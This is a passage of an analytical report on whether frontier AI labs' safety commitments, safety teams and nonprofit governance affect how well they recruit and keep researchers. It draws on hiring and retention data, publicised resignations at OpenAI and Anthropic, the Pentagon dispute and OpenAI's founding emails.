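The newest retention and flow figures for the labs come from Zeki Data, whose analysis Nolan described in August 2026. SignalFire's 2026 report has no new ones. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, sales staff and other non-technical employees, so its figures more closely reflect the researchers the labs compete for.

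In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Growth accounts for much of the difference between these ratios. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, and one doubles in size while the other grows by 10%, the first hires 11 people for each person who leaves and the second hires two, even though employees at both are equally likely to leave.

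Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction for this. Since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both labs grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of the technical staff it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21%. This is probably the best public evidence that Anthropic keeps technical staff better than OpenAI, though it doesn't show why.

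SignalFire's own hiring ratios are very different. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic was hiring only 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. With Zeki's growth rate, 2.68 would mean that Anthropic lost about 90% of its starting headcount in a year, which is inconsistent with 80% staying for two years. SignalFire counts many kinds of software engineer that Zeki may leave out, and the two firms' figures may cover different periods. Both firms rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third, but they differ widely on the size of Anthropic's lead.

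Zeki also found that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's chief executive publicly opposed the Pacing the Frontier letter, so if leavers had chosen mainly on safety, Meta probably wouldn't have attracted almost as many of them as Anthropic. Very high pay may have made up for Meta's position on safety.

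In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of the hires that Zeki tracked fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and Mistral, whose leaders disagree sharply about catastrophic risk, gained the most. A decline in DeepMind's appeal could explain both companies' gains, while a preference for safety could explain only Anthropic's.

### DeepMind's retention and other explanations

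DeepMind kept 78% of its recruits, almost the same share as Anthropic, which makes it harder to credit Anthropic's safety commitments with its lead. Yet engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic far more often than the reverse. DeepMind's leavers may have gone to Anthropic while Anthropic's went to startups or universities. In that case, the ratio of moves reflects where people go after leaving and has little to do with how many leave.

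If safety matters to researchers, DeepMind's retention should be high, since it has safety teams too. Its non-competes, which reportedly bind some researchers, could also raise retention. Equal retention doesn't rule out an effect on recruitment. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that technology companies active in open-source software attracted stronger engineers but didn't keep them any longer. A safety plan could likewise help a company recruit researchers without helping it keep them.

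At least five other differences between the labs could produce Anthropic's lead:

1. Company age. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so in early 2023 it had no long-serving staff, while some people at DeepMind had been there for a decade and may have wanted a change. Comparing people with the same length of service would remove this difference. SignalFire's retention rates roughly do so, and DeepMind nearly catches up.
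2. Growth. A lab that doubles in size needs new team leaders, so ambitious people have a reason to stay. If promotion explains low turnover, people in fast-growing teams should stay longer than colleagues at the same lab whose teams aren't growing. If safety explains it, the growth of a team should make little difference.
3. Hiring volume. An engineer can move only to a lab that has a job for her, and Anthropic has had many vacancies for its size. Analysts would need the number of offers each lab made to its rivals' staff, and the share who accepted.
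4. Share value. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) calculates that $100,000 of Anthropic shares granted in 2023 would be worth about $23 million on paper. If shares keep people there, departures should rise once employees have received all of theirs and can sell them. Staff who stay for the company's safety record should be less sensitive to those dates.
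5. Location and contracts. Many DeepMind researchers work in London, and moving to California can mean uprooting a family. Anthropic expects most staff in the office only about one week a month, which makes it easier to join from elsewhere. British non-competes also delay moves, and Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic* reports that John Jumper would probably not start there until 2027. The fair comparison is between people in the same city with similar contracts.

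A lab with a popular product grows quickly, which raises its share price and creates vacancies. An analyst who adjusts only for growth will therefore still attribute some of the product's effects to the lab's safety commitments. But adjusting for every difference between labs can hide a real effect, because it also removes any growth that a safety commitment caused by attracting good researchers.

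### What career records reveal about motives

In a much larger academic study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They counted a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They then ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it attracts workers from other high-scoring companies.

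AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top 10% of companies by number of AI workers hired made 56% of these hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Past success also helped a little. An American company that had already hired ten times as many AI workers as another was estimated to attract about 11 times as many new ones. Labs that attract people for any reason may therefore find it easier to attract more.

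But the top-ranked companies changed quickly. In an average year, 27% of the American companies in the top tenth by PageRank dropped out of it, compared with less than 10% in the equivalent ranking for other workers. Anthropic's lead may also be temporary. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that he thinks a lab's appeal is "cyclic", because people want to work wherever the best current model is. DeepMind's fall since 2023 fits his explanation.

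Companies that rose in the ranking tended to be worth more the following year, even after Li and colleagues accounted for workforce size. They suggest that new workers may bring valuable knowledge, or that good prospects may attract both workers and investors, but they can't tell which from their data. It is similarly hard to tell whether researchers move because of safety, since one who joins a lab for its safety plan and one who expects its shares to rise will have identical entries on their profiles.

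Such records can show who moved, when, and from which company. If they include good job descriptions, they may also show what work people did. They don't include the offers people refused, the pay they gave up, or the labs they never applied to. A safety commitment might have its largest effect on those decisions.

The study also can't rank the frontier labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed companies and it counts DeepMind as part of Alphabet. Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 partly because their data on moves got worse after that, just as competition between the labs grew rapidly. SignalFire and Zeki rely on similar public information from those later years, so they may also be missing moves.

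### Before and after a change in commitments

An analyst could estimate the effect of changing a safety commitment by tracking staff before and after one lab changed its commitment, and comparing them with staff at a similar lab that changed nothing. If a falling share price or a rival's hiring campaign were causing people to leave both labs, the second lab's losses would show roughly how many of the first lab's staff would have left anyway.

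Say labs A and B each have 1,000 capabilities staff and normally lose 60 of them in six months. Lab A then weakens its safety plan. Over the next six months A loses 90 people and B loses 72. B's losses rose by 12 without any change in its plan, so the analyst would subtract 12 from A's increase of 30 and attribute the remaining 18 departures to the weaker plan.

Even the estimate of 18 could easily be due to chance, because departures vary so much from one half-year to the next that its margin of error would be about 33 either way. An analyst would have to combine several changes at different labs, including some that made a lab's plan stricter, which should have the opposite effect. Safety staff would need a separate comparison, and since there are fewer of them, only a large effect would be visible.

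Knowing where people went after leaving would help too. If a weaker plan caused the departures, more leavers than before should join labs with stricter plans or leave the frontier labs altogether. If they went to whichever lab paid most, the timing of their departure might be a coincidence. The analyst could also check whether candidates with two offers became less likely to choose lab A after the change.

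A suitable change in safety commitments is hard to find. Four labs retreated from pledges to pause, so none of them can serve as the unchanged lab in a comparison. Anthropic revised its plan in 2026 while it was growing rapidly and preparing to sell shares to the public, which could also have affected whether researchers stayed. Employees may also hear about a change months before it is announced, so some may leave before the analyst starts counting departures.

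Much of this would require several labs to give the same outsider confidential records of teams, offers and share grants. Even then, dividing people into safety and capabilities staff would take judgement. When the engineer Arthur Conmy left Google for Anthropic to work on AI safety, Outlook Business described him as a contributor to Gemini 2.5 and AI coding, but he had also published research on interpretability. An analyst could count him either as a capabilities engineer drawn away by safety work or as a safety researcher who had changed employers.

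## Whether safety teams and published safety plans change who joins and leaves

When a lab closes a safety team or weakens its safety plan, some employees resign and explain why in public. Economists call such events natural experiments, because they change people's circumstances much as an experimenter might, and outsiders can observe the response. These experiments are crude, because the labs usually changed several things at once and journalists wrote mostly about senior people. But the people involved had real jobs at frontier labs, and many of them gave their reasons, which career records never include.

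### The founding of Anthropic

In 2020 and 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, left to start Anthropic. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage* (Low, 2026), they left because they believed OpenAI was rushing towards a commercial product and neglecting safety. Several of them had helped scale up the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, so their departure is the best example of a disagreement over safety causing a lab to lose people who knew how to build its strongest models.

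However, Anthropic's founders started their own company instead of joining a lab with a better safety plan. This also gave them control of the research and a large share of the profits if the company succeeded. People who simply wanted to run their own lab would have done the same. Amodei says that all the co-founders and almost all of the first 20 employees are still there, but they also own some of the most valuable shares in the industry.

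OpenAI recovered well enough to release ChatGPT in late 2022. By then, the people who thought it was moving too fast had started another company that trains frontier models, which is roughly what critics of safety-minded recruiting object to.

### The superalignment team

OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then but never delivered it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

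OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike resigned, so the dissolution can't be why he left. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, until they "finally reached a breaking point". The missing computing power fits that account better than any single announcement.

Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. By late August, he said, only about 16 were left. He described those who left as "individually giving up".

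Normal turnover doesn't explain a loss of 14 people. According to SignalFire, 67% of OpenAI's recruits stayed for at least two years. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Something else was driving this group out, but these figures don't establish that it was safety. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, was counting from memory, and he told Goldman that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left.

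Some departures probably also led to others. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, later resigned and cited a change in the company's culture after important colleagues had left. A lab that breaks a promise can therefore also lose people who never cared much about the promise but came to work with those who did.

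Of the researchers who left OpenAI, Leike went to Anthropic, Sutskever founded his own company, and others went to nonprofits or left AI development altogether.

OpenAI more than doubled in size while the safety researchers were leaving, so its hiring shows no sign of having suffered overall. If its treatment of the superalignment team put off many engineers, the company hired others. But that growth could hide difficulty in filling safety jobs or the loss of candidates OpenAI badly wanted.

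### Safety researchers moving both ways

In January 2026 Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike. During her three years at OpenAI, she founded the model policy team and led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental illness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. The article gives no reason for her move.

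No particular change in OpenAI's commitments explains when Vallone left, so it is not clear that she left over safety. She may have trusted Anthropic more, wanted to work for Leike, or grown tired of a subject that had brought lawsuits and Senate hearings. If she moved because of Leike, the broken promise of 2024 may have led another researcher to leave OpenAI almost two years later.

A few weeks later, Dylan Scandinaro left a safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for dealing with the dangers of its most powerful models. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, points out that Anthropic had the more cautious reputation. According to VKTR, Scandinaro wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having little time to prevent it.

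If he meant that, he took the job because he cares about safety. A safety researcher who thinks one lab is handling safety well and another isn't may reasonably decide that she would be more useful at the second. The job was also a promotion to a very visible post with high pay, so nobody can tell how much this reasoning influenced him. A move between OpenAI and Anthropic, in either direction, therefore doesn't by itself show what a researcher thinks of Anthropic's safety record.

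### The Pentagon agreement

A dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 is a better comparison. Anthropic had a $200 million contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February, and Sam Altman announced that evening that OpenAI had reached its own agreement.

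Anthropic and OpenAI, two similar labs, responded differently to the same demand within days of each other. OpenAI insists that its agreement contains the same two limits, so its staff could disagree about whether it had given anything up. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* notes that Anthropic wanted human oversight of autonomous weapons, while Altman spoke of human responsibility for the use of force. Someone could assign that responsibility after a weapon had fired.

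The day before the deal, more than 600 Google employees and 90 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Later, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked a court to side with Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal article identifies two senior people who left OpenAI soon after the deal. Neither was on the safety staff, so their departures are evidence about whether people who build the products respond to such decisions.

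Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and hardware, resigned because of the company's Pentagon deal and said so. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026), she calls it "a governance concern first and foremost" and objects that OpenAI rushed a decision about surveillance and lethal weapons. She also expressed deep respect for Altman and the team.

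It is less clear why Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, resigned four days after the Pentagon deal and joined Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal counted him among those who left over values and principles, and his announcement praised Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values". But according to exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he also wrote that people he trusted had moved there and that he had long been thinking of returning to technical research. He didn't explicitly mention the Pentagon, though his remark about supporting friends at Anthropic "at this important time" may refer to it.

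Four days is also very little time to arrange a job at a rival, so Schwarzer had probably been talking to Anthropic before OpenAI signed the deal. In that case, the deal at most settled a decision he had nearly made. So one capabilities leader left over a commitment, and another may have. Most of the 90 people who signed the letter seem to have stayed.

Altman responded by admitting that OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", answering questions in public and working with the department on additions to the agreement. This looks a little like the Race to the Top, since a lab clarified its limits after a rival had taken a stand. But customers were angry too, so Altman would have had good reason to make the changes even if no employee had complained. Removals of the ChatGPT app reportedly rose by 295%, and Anthropic's app overtook ChatGPT in the American App Store.

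The Wall Street Journal article also claims that the dispute helped Anthropic compete for talent. It cites Amodei, who told an investors' conference that Anthropic had lost only two people to Meta's recruiting campaign in 2025, while OpenAI had lost "several dozen". If that means 40, and OpenAI had four times as many staff, an OpenAI employee was five times as likely to leave for Meta. But Meta may have made far more offers at OpenAI, and these people made their choices months before the Pentagon dispute began.

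### Anthropic's revised safety plan

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the third version of its safety plan, published on 24 February, three days before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. GovAI points out that the company didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, and that it promised to match a rival's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. The new plan therefore removed a reason to work there for engineers who had joined because of the promise to pause, but not yet for those who cared about the existing safeguards.

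Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in early February, partly because of a decision to modify a long-held safety policy, The Wall Street Journal reported. If that policy was the safety plan, he left before outsiders could read the new version. In his farewell letter, he wrote more vaguely that he and the organisation "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder. He planned to study poetry rather than join a rival.

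That same week, research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the company had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she doubted these promises would last. Her case is unusual because she left over promises she expected the company to break later.

Some of the people who had vouched for Anthropic's old plan stayed. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the plan bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had once scolded a critic for missing how clearly the plan set out the conditions for a pause, was still at Anthropic in September. His colleague Sam Bowman defended the revision, saying the company had expected more progress by then on policy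 and cooperation between labs.

Habryka thinks the old plan gave these employees "social license to work at Anthropic" when friends and critics questioned their choice. This would explain how a pledge can help a lab recruit even though few people leave when the lab drops it. A new recruit needs an answer for her sceptical friends, but by the time the company drops the pledge, she has a team, a project and shares as reasons to stay. More charitably, she may agree with Anthropic that pausing alone would only let a less careful lab take the lead.

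thezvi also says that people made major life decisions in the belief that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, an earlier understanding that the company says it never promised to honour. Nobody has counted them.

Even good data on applications would be hard to interpret for these months. In one week, Anthropic abandoned its best-known promise and gave up a $200 million contract over two other promises. If more people applied in March, they might have been impressed by the stand against the Pentagon, unaware of the new safety plan, or attracted by an app at the top of the charts. Later changes are no easier to study, because Anthropic revised its policy so often in the lead-up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that there are no long periods of stable policy to compare.

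Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model, and it is too early to look for any effect on who joins or leaves. People who change jobs because of the delay will take weeks to negotiate and longer to update their profiles. The delay could attract researchers who want a slower pace and annoy engineers who came to train the largest models. Those engineers would be worth watching because they would have an obvious reason to go to a lab that was still training.

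### Leaving the race

Some people resign because they reject what all the leading labs are doing. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

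Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and they therefore had to get there first. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about the corners it would have to cut later.

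So Coxon didn't leave over a broken promise, and a slightly stricter safety plan probably wouldn't have kept him. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined after it dropped its promise to pause. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says, without giving a source, that Anthropic's reputation for safety helped attract him. If that is right, the reputation still helped Anthropic recruit someone to work on capabilities after it had dropped the pledge.

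He left two months before he would have received his first shares, which Anthropic's employees get after six months. Giving them up makes his alarm more credible than signing an open letter would, though he may also have wanted to be able to say that he had no stake in the company.

Two of his colleagues agreed with much of what he wrote but stayed at the company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. If Marks is right, worry alone doesn't predict well who will resign. Senior employees have the most influence, and usually the most shares, to lose by leaving.

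David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and argued for precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

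Robinson's case suggests that a written plan matters much less to insiders than how the company works from day to day. OpenAI still had the framework he had worked on, but Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying the company lacked "the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down.

He left rather than stay to push for changes in staffing and culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for anything else, and that he concluded pressure also had to come from outside. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention. Some people have accused departing researchers of taking part in a coordinated campaign, which those accused deny. Having a publicist doesn't make his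 reasons insincere, but the resignations people hear about are often ones that someone has prepared for the press.

Robinson left shortly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and some time after its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, left. So many departures might put off a candidate for a safety job there, but she might also see several vacancies with a lot to do, as Scandinaro apparently did.

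### Is a big safety team a good sign?

Candidates could try to judge a lab by the size of its safety team, but such numbers are hard to interpret. Kokotajlo's figures are among the few available. The 30 safety staff he counted at OpenAI in late 2023 were about 4% of the company, and the 16 who remained a year later were just under 1%. Much of that drop came from the company's growth. Even if none of the 30 had left, their share would have fallen below 2%.

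The answer also depends on who counts as safety staff, and a lab can choose the definition that gives the more flattering number. Some members of the superalignment team went on to do similar work elsewhere in OpenAI, so some of its research continued after the team was disbanded. Kokotajlo's total would have been much higher if he had included people who work on the safety of current products. Vallone's work on vulnerable users was certainly about safety, but a candidate worried about humans losing control of AI would learn little from how many people did it.

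The computing power a lab gives its safety researchers is a better guide to how much it values their work than hiring or public promises, because it is so expensive. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on computing. Employing two hundred safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $200 million, while reserving a fifth of its chips for them would cost $4 billion. Only a lab that valued their work highly would do that for long. The superalignment team's experience fits this reasoning, since OpenAI hired the researchers and publicly promised them chips but didn't hand the chips over.

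Comparing safety teams by headcount can mislead candidates when computing power is scarce. If one lab has 100 safety researchers sharing 1% of its computing power, and another lab with the same total computing power has 30 sharing 10%, each researcher at the second lab has about 33 times as much to work with.

Access to chips doesn't give a safety team any say over what the company releases. Robinson's reports accompanied 12 launches, and a lab that launches more models needs more people to write such reports, so its safety team can grow because the lab is releasing models faster. It would be more useful to know how often a safety team's objections have delayed a launch, and who overruled them when they didn't. Current staff can tell job candidates some of this in private, but other outsiders mostly find out when someone resigns.

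### The people who never apply

Suppose a lab breaks a safety promise, and five employees resign while 200 good candidates don't apply. Reporters interview the five, but the 200 are harder to identify because they have nothing to announce, and some never thought of themselves as candidates. If the lab still receives 2,000 applications for 100 jobs, it fills every post, and its managers may conclude that only the five minded much. The new recruits may be slightly weaker or more expensive, but the managers could easily blame that on competition from Meta.

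Promises that a lab keeps leave even less evidence of their effect on staff. An engineer who turns down a rival's job offer because her employer delayed a risky release stays in her job without announcing it. Public resignations therefore make it look as if commitments affect researchers' decisions only when a lab breaks them.

Differences in who joins each lab also make it hard to compare departures. Nolan notes that most of the public criticism from departing researchers has been aimed at OpenAI. But OpenAI had hired many people who cared about the dangers of AI, and had promised them a lot. xAI, which has little or no safety team, probably has fewer such people to lose. If researchers worried about AI avoid a lab from the start, it may have no resignations over safety.

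## Whether governance structures attract and hold staff

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a lab using its governance structure to recruit staff, largely because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. The public record of the dispute includes private emails, statements from former employees and weeks of sworn testimony.

### The founders' emails

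Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low and said he hoped the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure. He was asking them to accept less money to work for an employer that had no duty to make a profit, a trade-off economists call a compensating differential.

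OpenAI initially offered each founding member $175,000 and some shares in startups. Wojciech Zaremba accepted, although he had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. But he was also joining a small group of admired researchers at the beginning, which might have attracted him whatever OpenAI's legal structure was.

OpenAI's founders soon stopped relying on the mission alone. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers. He thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission but wanted to raise their pay anyway. The next day OpenAI gave them each another $100,000 a year and asked them to personally promise to ignore other offers.

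Two months later, Brockman was trying to hire Andrew Tulloch, the engineer whom Meta would pursue in 2025. Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and OpenAI's standard offer was about $300,000 including the bonus. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was very close to saying yes but worried about such a large pay cut. Musk told him to "go higher". The mission had apparently almost persuaded Tulloch, but the founders thought they needed to offer more money to hire him.

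In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He thought they should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety to keep it. He also wrote that OpenAI was losing people over pay, "but pretty much only on comp". If he was right, the nonprofit structure put off few researchers but couldn't keep those who had much better offers. But Musk had just told him that OpenAI was heading for certain failure, so Brockman had a reason to describe its problems as fixable with money.

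In January 2016, after Musk forwarded a warning that publishing AI research could be dangerous, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy until then "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a blog post about Musk but ended the quotation just before the part about recruitment.

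Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever defended openness partly as a way to hire people, and expected to drop it later. That supports the suspicion that labs make commitments to attract staff. But openness isn't a safety commitment, and he wanted to end it partly because it might become dangerous. He also wasn't writing about nonprofit control. Musk's draft and Brockman's email are better evidence that the founders saw the nonprofit as a way to recruit.

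### What recruiters told candidates

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Goldman (2025) reported the following April, in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that twelve former employees, most of whom had worked in safety or policy, wanted to submit a brief opposing the plan. In the brief, they recalled that recruiters commonly presented nonprofit control as a critical difference between OpenAI and competitors such as Google and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some people had turned down those two companies because they believed the nonprofit would keep development ethical.

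In its charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project and help it instead if that project came close to building AGI. The former employees argued that this promise was credible only while the nonprofit was in charge, because shareholders would want the company to keep competing.

The refused offers are the most useful part of the former employees' account because OpenAI and Anthropic both talk about safety, so a difference in governance is more likely to decide the choice between them. But it is unclear how many people turned down Anthropic for OpenAI, and Anthropic was a new company with less to offer in other ways. The former employees were also trying to persuade a judge that nonprofit control was important, often years after they had joined OpenAI.

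One of them, Todor Markov, went further and called the charter a "smoke screen", meant to attract and keep idealistic staff without restraining OpenAI's growth. Markov had concluded that Altman lied to employees about his role in making departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, and was therefore probably lying about the charter too. By then Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

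His charge is partly about what the founders intended, and their private writings don't fully support it. In a 2018 email to a co-founder, Brockman argued that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity. He would have had little reason to write that privately if the mission had been only a facade. But in an August 2017 journal entry, he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reported that he also worried about breaking assurances to Musk if OpenAI created a for-profit business. He seems to have believed in the mission and wanted to be rich, and candidates could have been hearing a sincere pitch from someone who would later support changing the structure.

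Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let the former employees file their brief. She said it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. Her refusal is therefore not evidence of whether recruiters made these promises.

Later that month, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that nine former employees had also signed an open letter against the plan. Five of them had backed the brief, so in total 16 former employees protested. Because they had all already left OpenAI, their objections can't show how many people would resign over its structure.

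In May 2025, OpenAI changed the plan and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. This made it harder for staff to judge what they were losing, and those who had joined because of nonprofit control could have seen the announcement as a victory or a defeat. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the nonprofit could still dismiss the business's directors, but those directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old rules put the mission first. SoftBank, a major investor that had made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring, said that nothing had really changed from its point of view.

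### OpenAI's case for changing the structure

OpenAI argues that its structure made it harder to hire people. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that restructuring would help it "better compete for capital and top talent". It had made a similar change in 2019, when it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could share the profits up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. OpenAI says it made the 2019 change partly because attracting and keeping researchers was becoming more expensive.

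A limit on profits can cost a candidate a lot if she expects the company to grow very fast. Suppose a lab gives an engineer an interest worth $1 million and caps it at $10 million. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it would otherwise reach $30 million, the cap reduces its expected value by $2 million. She would have to value nonprofit control at more than $2 million to prefer this offer to the same grant, uncapped, at a company without such control. The cap costs nothing to a candidate who thinks the interest will never be worth more than $10 million.

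OpenAI was defending its restructuring plan in court, so it had an interest in claiming that the plan would help with hiring. Raising money was probably a bigger reason for the change. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to fund developing safe and powerful AI. OpenAI's lawyers also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had refused to invest because of the existing structure. Even if the restructuring made no direct difference to candidates, the money could pay for the salaries and chips that attracted them.

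OpenAI and its former employees may both be right about how nonprofit control affects hiring. It could appeal strongly to a few people who worry about AI, while many others would prefer a larger share of the profits. As OpenAI grew, it had to hire more people from the second group.

Giving employees a share of the profits also meant they could lose money if the nonprofit's board put the mission ahead of the business. Brockman testified that his stake, for which he had paid nothing, was worth close to $30 billion. Other employees held far less.

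### The staff revolt of November 2023

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, relying partly on a report by Sutskever, one of its members. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026) describes Sutskever's testimony about the report, in which he accused Altman of persistent lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. By Monday, Microsoft had hired Altman and offered jobs to all 770 OpenAI employees, according to Newsday. Almost 95% of staff revolted, according to *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023). Five days after dismissing Altman, the board voted to bring him back.

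Recruiters had told candidates that a nonprofit board would be able to put the mission first, and OpenAI's board did remove a chief executive it no longer trusted, Sam Altman. Former director Tasha McCauley testified that when she joined the board she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the board could not resist pressure from employees, and Altman returned. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to Microsoft and to an "irreplaceable labor force".

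Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation but probably not a complete one. Brockman did resign in protest, but not everyone who wanted Altman back trusted him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, then the technology chief, testified that Altman had set executives against each other and undermined her, but she still wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

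Money mattered too. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, which let employees sell some of their shares to investors. In the 2025 letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted solely for financial reasons. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes a former employee, who had signed the employee letter supporting Altman, calling the lawyers' statement a "blatant lie". The former employee said that people had millions of dollars at stake and had often discussed how the dismissal would affect the sale.

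The same person added that many colleagues didn't really trust Altman but thought OpenAI would collapse unless they signed. If it had, they would have lost their jobs, teams and research as well as the value of their shares. Someone could therefore have signed mainly to save the company and also wanted the money. The lawyers denied only that money was the sole motive, so it could still have been a large one.

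Some people probably signed because their colleagues had. A commenter on the same article knew several employees who felt "overwhelming pressure" to sign, but guessed that such employees were a minority. A small group can start this pressure. For example, 300 of the 770 employees might sign because they want Altman back. Another 250 might then sign because they think the company can't survive without those 300, and 150 more because they don't want to be among the few who refused. The letter would have 700 names, but fewer than half of the signers would have cared whether Altman in particular was in charge.

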